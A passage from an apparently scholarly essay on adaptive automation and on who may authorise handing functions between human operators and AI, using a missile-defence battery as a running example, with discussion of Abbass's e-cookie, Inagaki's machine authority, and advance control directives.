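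Abbass takes three kinds of allocation logic from Rouse, which trigger a change based on a critical event, a continuous measurement, or a model's forecast. The 1992 Navy report credits Rouse only with measurement and modelling, and attributes critical-event logic to 1985 work by Michael Barnes and J. Grossman for the US Naval Weapons Center.

### Acting on an event

Under critical-event logic, a function changes hands when a specified external event occurs, such as an aircraft crossing a set range. The system has to sense the event and makes the change as soon as it occurs. The function can pass from human to machine or back. A battery might automate its launch preparations when a missile comes within 50 kilometres, or return classification to the officer when an airliner enters the area.

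Barnes and Grossman distinguished versions of this logic by how much they leave to the operator. Under emergency logic, the machine carries out the whole response alone. Under executive logic, the machine does the preparation and a person makes the final decision. A milder version automates only the less important display work, so the operator can concentrate on the event.

Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne air-defence system, used a simple form of critical-event logic when Parasuraman and colleagues described it in 1992. The ship's commander set a few rules, called doctrine, for the day's conditions. In one mode, the system prepared a missile when an enemy aircraft reached a specified range, but an operator still pressed the fire button. In the fully automatic mode, which the Navy meant for attacks too fast for people to react to, the system fired without the operator. The commander could therefore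 think through the allocation before combat, when there was time.

This logic ignores the operator's state. One missile crossing the 50-kilometre line on a quiet morning triggers help that the officer does not need, while thirty tracks just outside the line overload her without triggering any. The rules also cover only events that somebody foresaw, and several rules may interact in ways nobody intended. Aegis planners kept the rule base small so that they could understand its consequences.

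Many events also depend on a function that may be wrong. A rule about "a hostile missile within 50 kilometres" will change the allocation for an airliner that the software has mislabelled as a missile, just when the officer most needs to look at the track herself.

### Acting on a measurement

Under measurement-based logic, the system estimates the operator's workload, or another state such as attention, and reassigns a function when the estimate crosses a threshold. A common way to estimate workload is to give the operator a small extra task, such as acknowledging a light, and treat slow responses as a sign that she has little capacity left. According to the 1992 report, variations on this method were the most reliable measures of workload at the time.

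The main advantage of reallocating functions based on measurements of the operator is that it allows for differences between people. Such a system can help an average pilot and leave an excellent one alone, or help the same pilot only on a bad day. A fixed scheme designed for the average pilot takes work from an excellent one who could have handled it.

A workload measure must register short-lived changes and show what kind of work is causing the load. An officer whose eyes are fully occupied may still have no trouble with a radio call. If the system detects only that she is busy, it may take over the radio and leave her with the same overcrowded screen. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo put the delay in performance measures at tens of seconds to many minutes, which may be too long for a missile battery.

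The threshold creates a further difficulty. Suppose the battery's software scores the officer's workload from 0 to 1 every ten seconds and assigns classification to the machine when the score is above 0.7 and to her when it is below. She is classifying tracks when the readings begin.

| Workload reading | Who classifies, with one threshold at 0.7 | Who classifies, with thresholds at 0.8 and 0.5 |
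|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | Officer | Officer |
| 0.72 | Machine | Officer |
| 0.69 | Officer | Officer |
| 0.73 | Machine | Officer |

With one threshold, classification changes hands three times in thirty seconds, although her workload has hardly changed. Engineers usually fix this with hysteresis, which means using separate thresholds for handing the function to the machine and handing it back. If the machine takes over only above 0.8 and gives the function back only below 0.5, none of these readings triggers a handover.

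This stability makes the system slower to help. Suppose her workload really is climbing from 0.68, by 0.02 every ten seconds. It passes 0.7 after twenty seconds but doesn't pass 0.8 until seventy seconds, so help arrives fifty seconds later than it would with a threshold of 0.7. The return of the function to her is also delayed, because the machine keeps classifying until her workload has fallen well below the level at which it took over. Between the two thresholds, either she or the machine may hold the function, so the screen has to show her which.

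The gap must also be wider than the drop in workload that the handover causes. If her workload reaches 0.82 and losing classification lowers it by 0.35, the next reading is 0.47. That is below 0.5, so the machine returns the function, her workload jumps back to 0.82, and the cycle starts again. A designer can widen the gap, set a minimum time between changes, or estimate what her workload would be if she took the function back, which requires a model.

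### Acting on a forecast

Modelling-based logic is meant to move the function before the operator is overloaded. It needs information about upcoming tasks and a theory of how a person copes with them, but it does not have to measure the operator.

Queueing theory supplies one such model. In 1978 Walden and Rouse treated a pilot as a single server and each event that needed his attention as a customer waiting in line. The same idea can be applied to the battery. If the officer needs 20 seconds on average to classify a track, she can handle three a minute. For random arrivals and variable handling times, the standard formula for the average wait before she starts on a track is:

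wait = (a / s) / (s − a)

where *a* is the number of tracks arriving per minute and *s* is the number she can handle. At two arrivals a minute, a track waits about 40 seconds. At 2.7 a minute it waits three minutes. A modest rise in traffic therefore causes a very large rise in delay, and software that sees the traffic coming can move classification before the queue builds up.

Walden and Rouse tested their model on people who monitored simulated aircraft subsystems, sometimes while also steering along an easy or a difficult route. People took longer to deal with each subsystem event when they also had to steer, but the difficulty of the route did not affect that time. This suggests that, at least in tasks like these, designers may help someone more by relieving them of a second job entirely than by making that job easier.

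Other models help in choosing which function to move. In Christopher Wickens's multiple-resource theory, two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same mental resources, such as vision or spatial memory. Classifying and ranking tracks both involve studying the same picture, so handing over either task should relieve the officer more than handing over the radio.

A model depends on its theory, which may not hold in war. The queueing formula describes averages under steady traffic, but an enemy may send thirty missiles at once. The officer would need ten minutes to classify them at 20 seconds each, and the formula's three-minute average would not help her. The 1992 report warns that an adversary will use deception and new technology to make the environment unpredictable, so a model fitted to past exercises may be least accurate in the first minutes of a real attack.

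Each logic fails under different conditions, so there is a good case for combining them. A battery could use a forecast to warn the officer that she will soon need help, a workload measurement to confirm it, and a simple range rule as a backstop if both come too late. But the combination would be harder for her to predict than any single rule, and she would need to know which of them had just reassigned her work.

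### Experiments with controllers and uncrewed vehicles

Static automation often helps at the wrong time. In 1988, Earl Wiener called such automation "clumsy" because it can add work when people are already busy. For example, a late runway change may force a pilot to reprogram the flight computer during the last minutes of descent. The experiments on adaptive automation test whether better timing makes a difference.

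Hilburn and colleagues tested this in 1997 with military air traffic controllers, who used software that advised on the best descent path for each aircraft. The software was on throughout some sessions, only in heavy traffic in others, and only in light traffic in the rest. The researchers judged workload from pupil size and heart rate variability. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report that workload was significantly better when the software was on only in heavy traffic than in either of the other conditions.

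The trigger in that study was traffic density, not anything about the controllers. A battery could use the same trigger by counting tracks, without putting sensors on the officer. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants a simple allocation logic, but it does not show that software can measure an individual's workload well enough to allocate functions.

A second experiment, which Parasuraman and colleagues ran in 2007, did use individual performance as the trigger. Each participant supervised a drone and a ground robot in a simulated reconnaissance mission, identifying targets from the drone, planning routes for the robot, answering messages, and watching a map for icons that changed. In the adaptive condition, software took over target identification if a participant had noticed fewer than half of the icon changes. In the static condition, everyone received this help at a set point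 in the mission, and in the manual condition nobody did.

Participants with either kind of help noticed more changes afterwards than those without it. Those with adaptive help noticed the most and also did better on questions about the threat from enemy units. Both kinds of help lowered reported workload compared with manual control, but the published summary reports no workload advantage for adaptive over static help.

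The researchers also called the static condition "model-based", because they set its timing to the moment when a model predicted that people would perform poorly. The experiment was therefore closer to a comparison of measurement with forecasting than of a changing allocation with a truly fixed one. Measurement worked better, which fits the idea that people reach their limits at different times. The analysis compared performance before and after a single point at which help could arrive, so it offers little evidence about functions that move back and forth.

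The 2007 article gives neither sample sizes nor effect sizes for these two studies. A statistically significant result is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but a commander also needs to know whether the officer would notice one extra change in every hundred or one in every five. The article mentions a third study, by Kaber and Riley in 1999, in which adaptive help triggered by a secondary task improved performance at finding targets. The results agree in direction and justify building adaptive systems for trial, but they are too limited to justify a particular threshold for a missile battery.

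Regulators have had trouble with the same question. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who work at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reviewed function-allocation methods for the commission in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role …*. They cite an evaluation that found the commission's guidance on adaptive automation adequate for reviewing how a system monitors and detects failures, but insufficient on triggering conditions and operators' changing roles. The commission therefore still lacked detailed criteria for judging a designer's choice of trigger, more than thirty years after the Navy report set out the main ones.

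### The cost of a handover

Abbass concedes that changing the allocation can itself make the whole system less safe by distracting people and disturbing their awareness of the situation. Charles Billings and David Woods had warned in 1994 that an operator may be unable to predict what an adaptive system will do next. An officer who does not know whether she or the machine is classifying tracks may duplicate the machine's work or leave the tracks unclassified.

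In the threshold example, if the officer needs five seconds to notice and absorb each handover, three handovers take up fifteen of the thirty seconds in which they occur, so logic meant to relieve her uses half her time. Receiving a function is usually harder than losing one, because she has to work out what the machine has already done with each track.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo reply that several simulation studies found no such harm to awareness, and their own drone experiment found an improvement. They add that nobody knows whether these results would hold in practice. The objection seems strongest against frequent or unannounced changes and much weaker against a single well-timed change, which is mainly what the drone experiment tested.

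Designers can make each change less disruptive by announcing it. In a 2006 study that Wickens describes in Hancock and colleagues, sound and visual cues about adaptive automation helped people supervising a remote rover perform better and lose less awareness. The Illinois team's 1975 cockpit display used similar cues. A yellow indicator meant that the computer could not finish a task but could hold the situation until the pilot had time for it, while red meant that it needed him at once. When a battery returns classification to an officer, it could similarly keep the machine's labels in place until she confirms that she has taken over.

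Another answer is to let the operator choose when to change the allocation. Researchers call this adaptable, as opposed to adaptive, automation. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe a version in which the operator calls prepared "plays" during a mission, much as a team captain might. The operator is less likely to be surprised by a change she ordered, but deciding when to order it adds to her work when she is busiest.

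A rule the crew agreed in advance partly avoids both problems. Barnes and colleagues give the example of an incoming missile, where the operator can override the automation until a critical time limit, after which the defences act automatically. She does not have to decide under pressure when to hand over control, and a countdown can show her exactly when the handover will happen.

### Reading workload from the brain

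Measuring workload can also distract an officer if she has to acknowledge lights or rate her own stress. Augmented cognition tries to avoid this by inferring her state from her brain activity. Abbass defines it as adaptive allocation based on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Hans Berger published the first human EEG recordings in 1929. The US Department of Defense began projects on biocybernetics and brain-computer interfaces in the 1970s, and the name "augmented cognition" came from its work in the early 2000s.

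In a typical system, engineers first record an operator's signals under light and heavy workloads, then use the recordings to train a classifier, a program that learns to tell the two states apart. During the mission, the classifier continuously receives the operator's signals, often with heart and eye data, and notifies the automation when she appears to need help.

This is still measurement-based logic, but it works where behaviour reveals little about the operator's state. The officer in the approval-only battery may press no buttons for an hour, so her performance does not show whether she is alert, overloaded or half asleep. Her brain signals can be measured even when she does nothing.

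Physiological measures are also hard to interpret. The size of a brain response means little without details of the task and the recording, whereas a reaction time of 200 milliseconds means much the same in any task. The 1992 report listed electrical noise in the cockpit, cost and pilots' mistrust among the obstacles, and in 2007 Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo still considered the method unproven for rugged field use. Even a perfect sensor would remove only the distraction of being measured, and the officer would still have to adjust to the handover that followed.

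Abbass objects instead that the logic behind these systems was too simple. Designers fixed it before deployment and it did not change afterward, so it could not match the complexity of the AI whose work it was supposed to allocate.

### E-cookies and lost trust

Abbass's alternative is the "e-cookie", a software agent that manages the relationship between a person and an AI system but does not do the task itself. If someone plays chess with advice from an AI, the e-cookie presents that advice at a pace and in a form the player can use. It infers the person's state from brain signals, heart rate, eye movements and voice, and uses data from the AI to follow the task and predict what comes next. It then learns when and how to change the allocation. Abbass presents this as a design and reports no trial of it.

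The e-cookie also adds loss of trust in a function's holder as a reason to move the function. Abbass gives two cases. If an attacker hacks or spoofs the machine, the e-cookie moves some of the machine's functions to the human. If the e-cookie detects a suspicious change in the human's identity, it moves some of the human's functions to the machine.

Hacking and spoofing need different responses. A hacker who alters the battery's classification software leaves the radar picture intact, so giving classification to the officer is a sound remedy. An enemy who spoofs the radar with false echoes corrupts the picture, so the officer sees the same false tracks as the software. Moving the function to her helps only if she has an independent check, such as a second radar or a radio call to the aircraft. The e-cookie also needs an independent source, because a machine that receives consistent false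 data may show no sign of trouble.

An enemy is likely to combine deception with a large raid, when the officer's workload is highest. The workload trigger would then give classification to the machine while the trust trigger took it away, and Abbass offers no rule for which should prevail. An attacker who understood the system might leave the officer with thirty tracks to classify just by making the machine look compromised, without successfully spoofing the radar.

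The identity case has a problem with false alarms. Suppose the e-cookie checks the officer's identity once a minute and wrongly raises the alarm once in 10,000 checks. Over a year of continuous operation, it would make 525,600 checks and raise about 53 false alarms, or one a week. Real impostors at a guarded console are presumably much rarer, so nearly every alarm would be false. The errors would also tend to cluster when the officer is afraid or injured, because fear and injury can change a person's voice, heart rate and gaze.

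Letting the machine take over classification after such an alarm may be a reasonable precaution, but giving it the authority to fire would be far more serious, because doubt about one officer is not evidence that the machine should decide alone. A battery normally has other people in its chain of command, so the safer response is to suspend that officer's authority and call one of them. Abbass's examples omit this option because they pass functions only between the human and the machine.

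The e-cookie would be a valuable target, since anyone who controlled it could decide which functions went to humans and which to AI. Abbass recognises part of this problem, warning that an unskilled allocation agent could destroy trust in the system it manages. He also lists as unsolved the problem of assessing the safety of an AI that keeps learning behaviours its designers never saw. Adding a second e-cookie to monitor the first would only raise the same question about the second.

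Aegis planners partly addressed this by keeping their rules few enough to understand. A learning e-cookie is more flexible but harder to understand. Designers could partly make up for this by specifying functions it may never move, capping the number of changes it can make per minute, and keeping a log that an independent team can inspect. They could also give the crew a switch that freezes the current allocation. To use the switch during a raid, though, the officer would first have to notice that the e-cookie was making bad changes, and it might already have moved the functions that would have let her notice out of her hands.

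## Who may authorise a change of allocation

A freeze switch lets the crew stop changes that software has already begun to make. A designer can also require consent before each change. Abbass separates the allocation agent, which works out that a function should move, from the authoriser, which accepts or rejects that recommendation. A human or an AI can fill either role, and the allocation agent may also be the authoriser if someone has delegated that authority to it.

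If the battery's software detects that the officer is falling behind and proposes to take over classification, the software is the agent and she is the authoriser. The roles are reversed if she tries to hand over the tracks and the software declines because its radar data are too poor. She fills both roles if she can move the function just by pressing a button, and the software fills both if it takes the tracks without her approval.

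The designer has to name an authoriser for each function, rather than one for the whole battery, because permission to reallocate one function does not extend to the others. For example, a program that may reassign classification is not thereby allowed to reassign firing.

Authority to change an allocation also comes in degrees. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, describes a car whose lane-keeping system detects that the driver has hardly steered for a while. The system should therefore return the steering to him. At Level 4 on Sheridan's scale, the car tells him he seems bored, and at Level 5 it offers to let him drive. If he is half asleep, neither message will get him to take over. At Level 6 the car announces that it will hand over in a few seconds, and he can refuse. At Level 7 it tells him just after the handover. At Level 8 or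 higher it gives him no message, and he finds out when the car drifts towards the edge of the lane.

### When a machine may act without an order

Many specialists in aircraft automation hold that the human must always have the final say, a principle called human-centred automation. Under it, a machine may propose a change but never authorise one, so designers must not go above Level 5. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, accepts the principle as reasonable but argues that it is not always right.

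Part of his case comes from William Rouse, who pointed out that people have the least attention to spare for a helper when they most need one. Someone with time to instruct and supervise the helper could probably have done the job alone. An officer with thirty tracks on her screen would struggle to consider a proposal about who should classify them.

Some combat aircraft already carry a computer that can take control without an order. When it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it issues a "pull-up" warning. If the pilot pulls up hard, the computer does nothing more, but if he doesn't respond, it takes control and flies the manoeuvre itself.

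Inagaki's most detailed argument concerns an engine failure during take-off. Below a certain speed, V1, the pilot should stop, and above it he should continue the take-off and then make an emergency landing. Near V1 he has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, interpret it, decide and begin to brake. Inagaki built a probability model in which the alert may be false and the pilot may judge it correctly, misjudge it or hesitate. He assigned a loss to each kind of mistake, whether a needless stop, a needless take-off or a runway overrun. He then compared the expected loss when the pilot decides with the expected loss when the computer does.

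Inagaki concludes that neither the pilot nor the computer should hold authority throughout the take-off. If the alert comes far below V1, the take-off decision speed, the pilot should have authority, even allowing for hesitation. If it comes so late that neither could begin stopping before V1, the computer should have authority. Between these points, who should have it depends on the circumstances.

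The result partly depends on the cockpit display. An "engine failure" alert means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and the pilot has to work out which applies. If the display shows "Go" or "Abort" instead, pilot and computer have the same expected loss in the last phase of the model. In a 1999 flight simulator experiment by Inagaki and two colleagues, the better display helped participants decide correctly, but some with full authority still overran the runway, while nobody did when the computer could take over.

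Take-off is a favourable case for machine authority because the right decision changes at a known speed, V1. A battery officer has no such threshold, and experiments on more general tasks give mixed results. In 1991 Hancock, Arthur and Caird found that people managed resources more efficiently when they chose when to use automation. Harris and colleagues later found that leaving the choice to people worked less well when workload changed abruptly, and that tired people often failed to switch the automation on when they should have. Missile raids are abrupt and crews at war are tired, so the later findings seem more relevant to the battery.

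### What the operator has to understand

Inagaki, quoted by Abbass, says a machine may act to preserve safety without an explicit order, provided the operators have "a clear understanding about the circumstances and corresponding actions", meaning they know when it will act and what it will do.

An accident at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994 shows why both parts matter. The pilot of an Airbus unintentionally commanded a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. He then decided to land but did not follow the procedure for cancelling the command. When he pushed on the controls, the autopilot counteracted the push as if it were a disturbance. He pushed harder, and the aircraft crashed. He knew which mode the autopilot was in, so he understood the circumstances, but he apparently did not understand how the autopilot would respond to him.

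A short, fixed list of rules like the one in Aegis can meet this condition more easily than a learning e-cookie. If the software keeps adjusting its criteria, what the officer learned about it in March may be wrong by June. Designers could let it learn only between missions, but they would then lose some of the flexibility that is the reason for having it.

The condition also does not require the officer to agree with the machine's rule. She may understand that the machine will take over her tracks when her workload score passes 0.8 and still think 0.8 is too low. She won't be surprised when it happens, but someone still has to decide whether the rule is a good one.

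### The price of a wrong intervention

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, put the case for machine-initiated changes into probabilities. In their example, the car ahead brakes sharply and the driver does nothing. A computer can either warn him or apply the brakes itself. Assuming that its checks on the traffic and on the driver fail independently, the chances of preventing an accident are:

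prevented by a warning = P(detects danger) × P(detects inaction) × P(driver responds)

prevented by braking = P(detects danger) × P(detects inaction)

Automatic braking can never do worse than a warning on this measure, because the last term in the first line cannot exceed 1. Suppose the computer detects 95% of dangers and 98% of cases in which the driver is not braking, and drivers respond in time to 70% of warnings. A warning then prevents about 65% of these accidents, and automatic braking prevents about 93%.

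The drawback is false alarms. A needless warning is annoying, but needless emergency braking may cause the car behind to hit this one. Danger is also rare, so false alarms can outnumber real ones, as with the e-cookie's identity checks. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 moments when the driver is not braking are dangerous, and that the computer wrongly detects danger in 1% of the safe ones. Braking prevents about 28 more accidents than warnings do but causes about 980 needless stops, or 35 for each extra accident prevented.

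Whether 35 to 1 is a good rate depends on what the machine does each time. If it takes over classification needlessly, the officer is confused for a few seconds and can take the function back. Preventing one disaster would justify thirty-five such episodes, but not thirty-five launches at harmless tracks. It can therefore be reasonable to let software authorise one kind of change but not another, even when the probabilities are the same.

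People are more willing to accept some of these interventions than others. In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that blocked a lane change they wanted to make, even though the experimenters had programmed the computer never to misjudge the traffic. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine doing what they failed to do, but may resist one that overrules them.

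Their remedy is to let the human take authority back. In the car, the steering wheel stiffens, but a confident driver can push through the resistance. The battery's system could likewise take over neglected tracks automatically but let the officer reclaim any of them with a deliberate action, such as holding down a key for a second. This would help prevent careless mistakes, but it would not stop an officer who was confident and wrong.

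### Time, skill and severity

Abbass extends Inagaki's argument from safety to risk in general. He names three factors that should determine who authorises a change: time criticality, the skill to judge, and the severity of the consequences.

Time criticality depends on a subtraction:

margin = time available − time needed

A decision becomes time-critical as the margin between the time available and the time needed approaches zero. Abbass's example is an aircraft on autopilot, whose allocation agent detects bad weather five minutes ahead. The agent judges the conditions too complex for the autopilot and hands control to the pilot. Suppose she needs 90 seconds to get over her surprise, understand the situation and prepare to act. With 300 seconds' warning, she has 210 to spare. With five seconds' warning, she is 85 seconds short, so the handover fails.

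Abbass advises that in such cases either the machine must decide or someone must evaluate the consequences of doing nothing. In the aircraft example, this advice seems harder to follow than it sounds. The agent called on the pilot because the autopilot was unsuitable, and the autopilot remains unsuitable even though five seconds is too little time for the pilot to take over.

People typically have little time to respond to an automated warning. According to Inagaki, an airliner's collision-avoidance system issues its advice 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and pilots should respond within five seconds. The most urgent terrain warning comes 20 to 30 seconds ahead, and a car's collision warning only a few seconds ahead. Even with enough time, people may not follow the advice. In July 2002 two airliners collided over southern Germany after one crew descended as its system advised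 and the other descended despite advice to climb, which the system had no authority to enforce.

Asking for authorisation uses up some of the time available. If a missile is 40 seconds away and the officer needs 10 seconds to consider a proposed handover, the new holder of the function has at most 30 seconds to perform it. If the software proposes the change 20 seconds late, the officer may no longer have time for a decision she could otherwise have made, and the rule about time criticality would then favour giving the authority to the machine. Anyone reviewing such a change should therefore check when the software first had the information to propose it.

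Skill to judge means skill at deciding whether the function should move, which differs from skill at performing it. An officer who classifies tracks expertly may not know how well the software copes with jamming. Software may classify well in ordinary conditions but be unable to detect when conditions are no longer ordinary. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of a ground robot's sensor that reports 95% confidence that an enemy truck is ahead. That figure describes how well the image fits the model, and an enemy could produce the same reading with cardboard cut-outs. An allocation agent that relied on it would then leave the function with the sensor when it should be reassigned.

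Severity is harder to apply than the other two factors because both choices may have severe consequences. The software may mislabel an airliner if it wrongly takes over classification, but if the officer wrongly refuses to let it, a missile may get through while she works down the queue. Severity is therefore a reason to choose the authoriser more carefully, but not a basis for choosing one over the other. The danger of rare, catastrophic errors is a separate argument for caution.

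Abbass combines the factors in a chart of recommended authorisers, which designers can adapt. When there is plenty of time, a human could authorise a change even if the machine is also skilled enough. If the human is overloaded, a skilled machine could authorise it instead.

### When neither can judge

The hardest case is when neither the human nor the machine can judge a proposed change of allocation. Suppose an enemy sends thirty objects towards the battery, and many are decoys of a new type. The officer is overloaded, so the software proposes to take over classification. She doesn't know whether it can tell these decoys from missiles, and its confidence scores can't be relied on because it has never processed data on this type of decoy.

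According to Abbass, designers should deal with this case through analysis before they build the system. They should find the situations in which neither party could judge, then make sure that one party acquires the skill. For the battery, they might teach officers how the classifier fails, or add a program that compares incoming tracks with those in the training data and flags unfamiliar ones.

This is good advice for every gap that designers can foresee. It helps much less with the new decoys, which the enemy may have built after the battery entered service, partly in response to how its classifier works. Designers can still work out in advance what happens when nobody is fit to authorise a change. But a battery under attack has no equivalent to a self-driving car stopping at the roadside, since holding fire may let a missile through and firing may destroy an airliner.

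The least bad default is probably to leave each function where it is, alert a higher headquarters and use any independent source of information, such as a second radar. That avoids adding the confusion of a handover to a problem nobody understands. But if the officer has already fallen far behind, leaving classification with her means many objects will arrive unclassified. Designers should choose between these harms beforehand and tell the commander which they chose.

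### Seven divisions of control

Every authorised change alters how much control the human keeps. Abbass's table of control, whose ratings appeared earlier, also lists a risk for each way of dividing a decision's four components. In the table, H stands for human.

| Human control | Sense-making | Decision | Ability to execute | Authority to execute | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | H | H | H | H | Overload and human error in complex tasks |
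| High | AI | H | H | H | Biased analysis leads the human to unfair decisions |
| High | H | AI | H | H | The human answers for unethical or unlawful recommendations |
| Medium | AI | AI | H | H | The human lacks the information to judge the decision |
| Low | AI | AI | AI | H | The human approves without knowing the reasons |
| Low | AI | AI | H | AI | The AI directs the human into wrong actions |
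| None | AI | AI | AI | AI | Legal responsibility and accountability are unclear |

Even absolute human control carries a risk, so the table is not a simple scale from safe to dangerous. If the officer keeps classification during a large raid, she has more control but may make more mistakes.

The medium row and the first low row differ only in who can execute the decision, and Abbass describes their risks in nearly the same way. He doesn't explain why one deserves a better rating. One possible reason is that a person who has to carry out an action takes longer over it and may notice something wrong, while someone who only authorises it can do so with a single keystroke.

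That first low row describes the approval-only battery. Abbass calls the officer's accountability "blinded" because the officer answers for the decision but cannot see the basis for it.

An officer's approval is worth little when she cannot tell which recommendations are wrong. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 are wrong. If she rejects 50 at random, she will on average stop two or three of the wrong ones and 47 or 48 of the sound ones. Where most missed interceptions would do serious harm, she does better to approve everything. Her approval then adds no protection, although she can still be blamed for the result. Devitt uses the term "cooked apples" for people in this position, meaning sane, well-meaning soldiers who have lost their grasp of events because the system gives them too small a part in the decision.

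Abbass says this row carries the risk "in the absence of transparency and explainability", so a designer might reduce the risk without reallocating any function. The screen could show the officer a track's speed, height, transponder signal and second-ranked classification. If 10 of the 50 wrong recommendations involved an object flying at an airliner's speed on a published air route, she could catch those, but she would still miss the other 40 and any error caused by the radar data itself.

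The row also matters for reallocation, because an officer can put herself in the position it describes by authorising a handover. When she agrees to hand over classification, she still knows the radar picture and can judge the proposal on its merits. A minute later she knows much less, but has to judge whether to take the function back. Designers could allow for this by making the return easier to authorise than the handover. She should be able to reclaim classification without showing that the software has made a mistake.

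### Authorising a change in advance

If the officer cannot judge a proposal during the raid, someone might judge it beforehand. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes a formal way to do this, called an advance control directive. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients have used advance care directives since the 1970s to refuse treatments in case they later become unable to decide.

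She is concerned with systems that people cannot supervise in real time. Some act too fast, such as software that counters a cyberattack. Others act so slowly that human attention fades, such as an uncrewed submarine on a long patrol, or involve many machines acting at once. Her less controversial examples include robots that search collapsed tunnels for miners. She argues only that any justified use of autonomous weapons should have a directive behind it, not that such weapons are justified in general.

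To write a directive, a commander first works through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers, decision scientists and experienced operators. They slow down the fast systems and speed up the slow ones so that people can follow each decision. The team then sets the conditions for each action, what the system may and may not do, and how much risk the commander accepts. The directive also records the system's weaknesses, the setting it is suitable for and who is responsible for what. During the mission, the system compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive, acts within the limits and keeps a record for the commander to review.

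Devitt designed these directives for systems out of human contact, but the same method could govern a change of allocation in the battery. A directive might let the software take over classification when more than twelve unclassified tracks are within 50 kilometres and the officer has not answered a proposal within eight seconds. The same directive might forbid the software to take over firing under any conditions, and it might expire at six the next morning.

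Weighing a handover in advance leaves less to decide during an attack. An officer who needs 90 seconds to weigh a handover cannot do so when a missile is 40 seconds away. If her commander spent two days weighing it the week before, she only has to decide during the raid whether to veto it, and she has eight seconds for that. The commander could also consult people who could not be brought into a battery's control room during an attack.

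Devitt sets demanding standards for this kind of consent. A medical directive carries more weight when the patient has had several well-informed conversations with experts than after a single conversation. A commander who receives only the facts that suit somebody's agenda has not freely authorised anything. The commander needs to know how the system reasons and fails, and to be able to think in probabilities. A senior officer who takes charge of several such systems should understand each directive and accept responsibility for its use.

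Devitt leaves open whether the commander who writes a directive should also be the one who fights under it. If a colonel signs the battery's directive and a lieutenant works under it, the colonel has supplied the authority, but the lieutenant needs the understanding that Inagaki requires. She would have to study and rehearse the directive before her shift, or its first use could surprise her as much as an unauthorised change would.

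### When conditions change

Consent to a change of allocation may no longer fit the situation a few days later. For example, the airport beside the battery might have reopened, so that the twelve unclassified tracks now include airliners.

Devitt argues that advance consent can still count as human authority, within limits. People often feel responsible for things they set in motion long before, as a gardener does for a harvest six months after planting. A commander who has foreseen a situation in enough detail can be responsible for what happens in it, even when out of contact. Unlike a human subordinate, the machine also cannot change its mind about the agreement or depart from the authorised actions.

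Wood (2026) similarly argues that limits set before deployment can keep a weapon under meaningful human control even if nobody can intervene afterwards. He compares such a weapon to an office thermostat that he can adjust only in the morning. If a colleague with an illness that makes cold rooms dangerous visits that afternoon, the thermostat may lower the temperature and harm him. Wood holds that he still controlled the thermostat and is at fault for not thinking of his colleague. By this reasoning, if conditions changed, the battery's commander would still have authority and would be answerable for failing to plan for the change.

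This seems right about blame when the commander could have foreseen the change, but it is less convincing about control. If the airport reopens for an unexpected emergency landing, the commander did not choose to put those passengers at risk, and he was not negligent in failing to consider them. A directive can show that he authorised the rule, but not that he would have wanted it applied to them.

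Devitt acknowledges a further reason for doubt from medicine. Much evidence indicates that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and planning conversations rarely cover what later happens. She warns that anyone planning for war should take this seriously, and adds the example of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. She replies that machines, unlike patients, can be restricted to a few functions for which planning is feasible, but leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough even then.

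The medical comparison is weak in two other ways. A patient's directive usually guides a relative or doctor, who can recognise a situation the patient didn't foresee. The battery's software has no such interpreter, so the obedience that Devitt counts as an advantage becomes a weakness when the directive no longer fits. Also, unlike a patient, a commander consents to risks to other people. Devitt answers that commanders face legal consequences and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong. That may make them careful, but it doesn't mean the passengers have consented.

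Some critics would reject such general permission for the use of force. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the British organisation Article 36 with putting human control at the centre of the debate by arguing that international law should require it over individual attacks. A directive that covered a whole night's firing would be hard to reconcile with that demand. A directive that let software only classify tracks, while an officer approved each launch, would formally meet it, but whether it served the demand's purpose would depend on how much the officer could still see of the reasons for each launch.

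Advance authorisation is easiest to justify when the change is reversible and someone is present to reverse it. A commander might consent in advance to software taking over classification for ten minutes while the officer remains at the console. Consenting in advance to the software firing without her needs a much stronger justification, because nobody can recall an interceptor that has already hit an airliner.

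Even the modest version depends on recognising when the directive no longer applies. If the software makes that judgement, an enemy who deceives its sensors can keep an outdated permission in force. The commander can reduce this danger by making the permission expire on a signal the software does not have to interpret, such as a set time, a telephone call from the airport tower or a switch within the officer's reach.

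## Severe and rare errors: the fragility argument

Commanders who authorise software in advance and people who train AI systems for war both have to foresee the situations those systems will face. Both will miss some, and Simpson and colleagues argue that they are most likely to miss the events that matter most, such as the outbreak of a major war. They warn of a "fragility trap", in which a force that hands functions to AI to respond faster performs better in ordinary conditions but becomes more exposed to catastrophic failure in extraordinary ones.

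The argument's idea of fragility comes from Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events. A fragile system's losses grow faster than the shocks that cause them. For example, a fleet might lose one ship to a raid of ten missiles but five to a raid of twenty. The fleet's record against small raids would make it look much safer than it is.

### Rare events and incomplete models

The argument starts from the fact that states rarely fight conventional wars against each other. A command system may monitor a rival for decades before a war begins, yet failing to detect its start could leave the state exposed to a surprise attack. An enemy also tries to make its opening move as great a shock as possible. Unlike a flood, it can study the command system and attack in a way the system is not prepared for.

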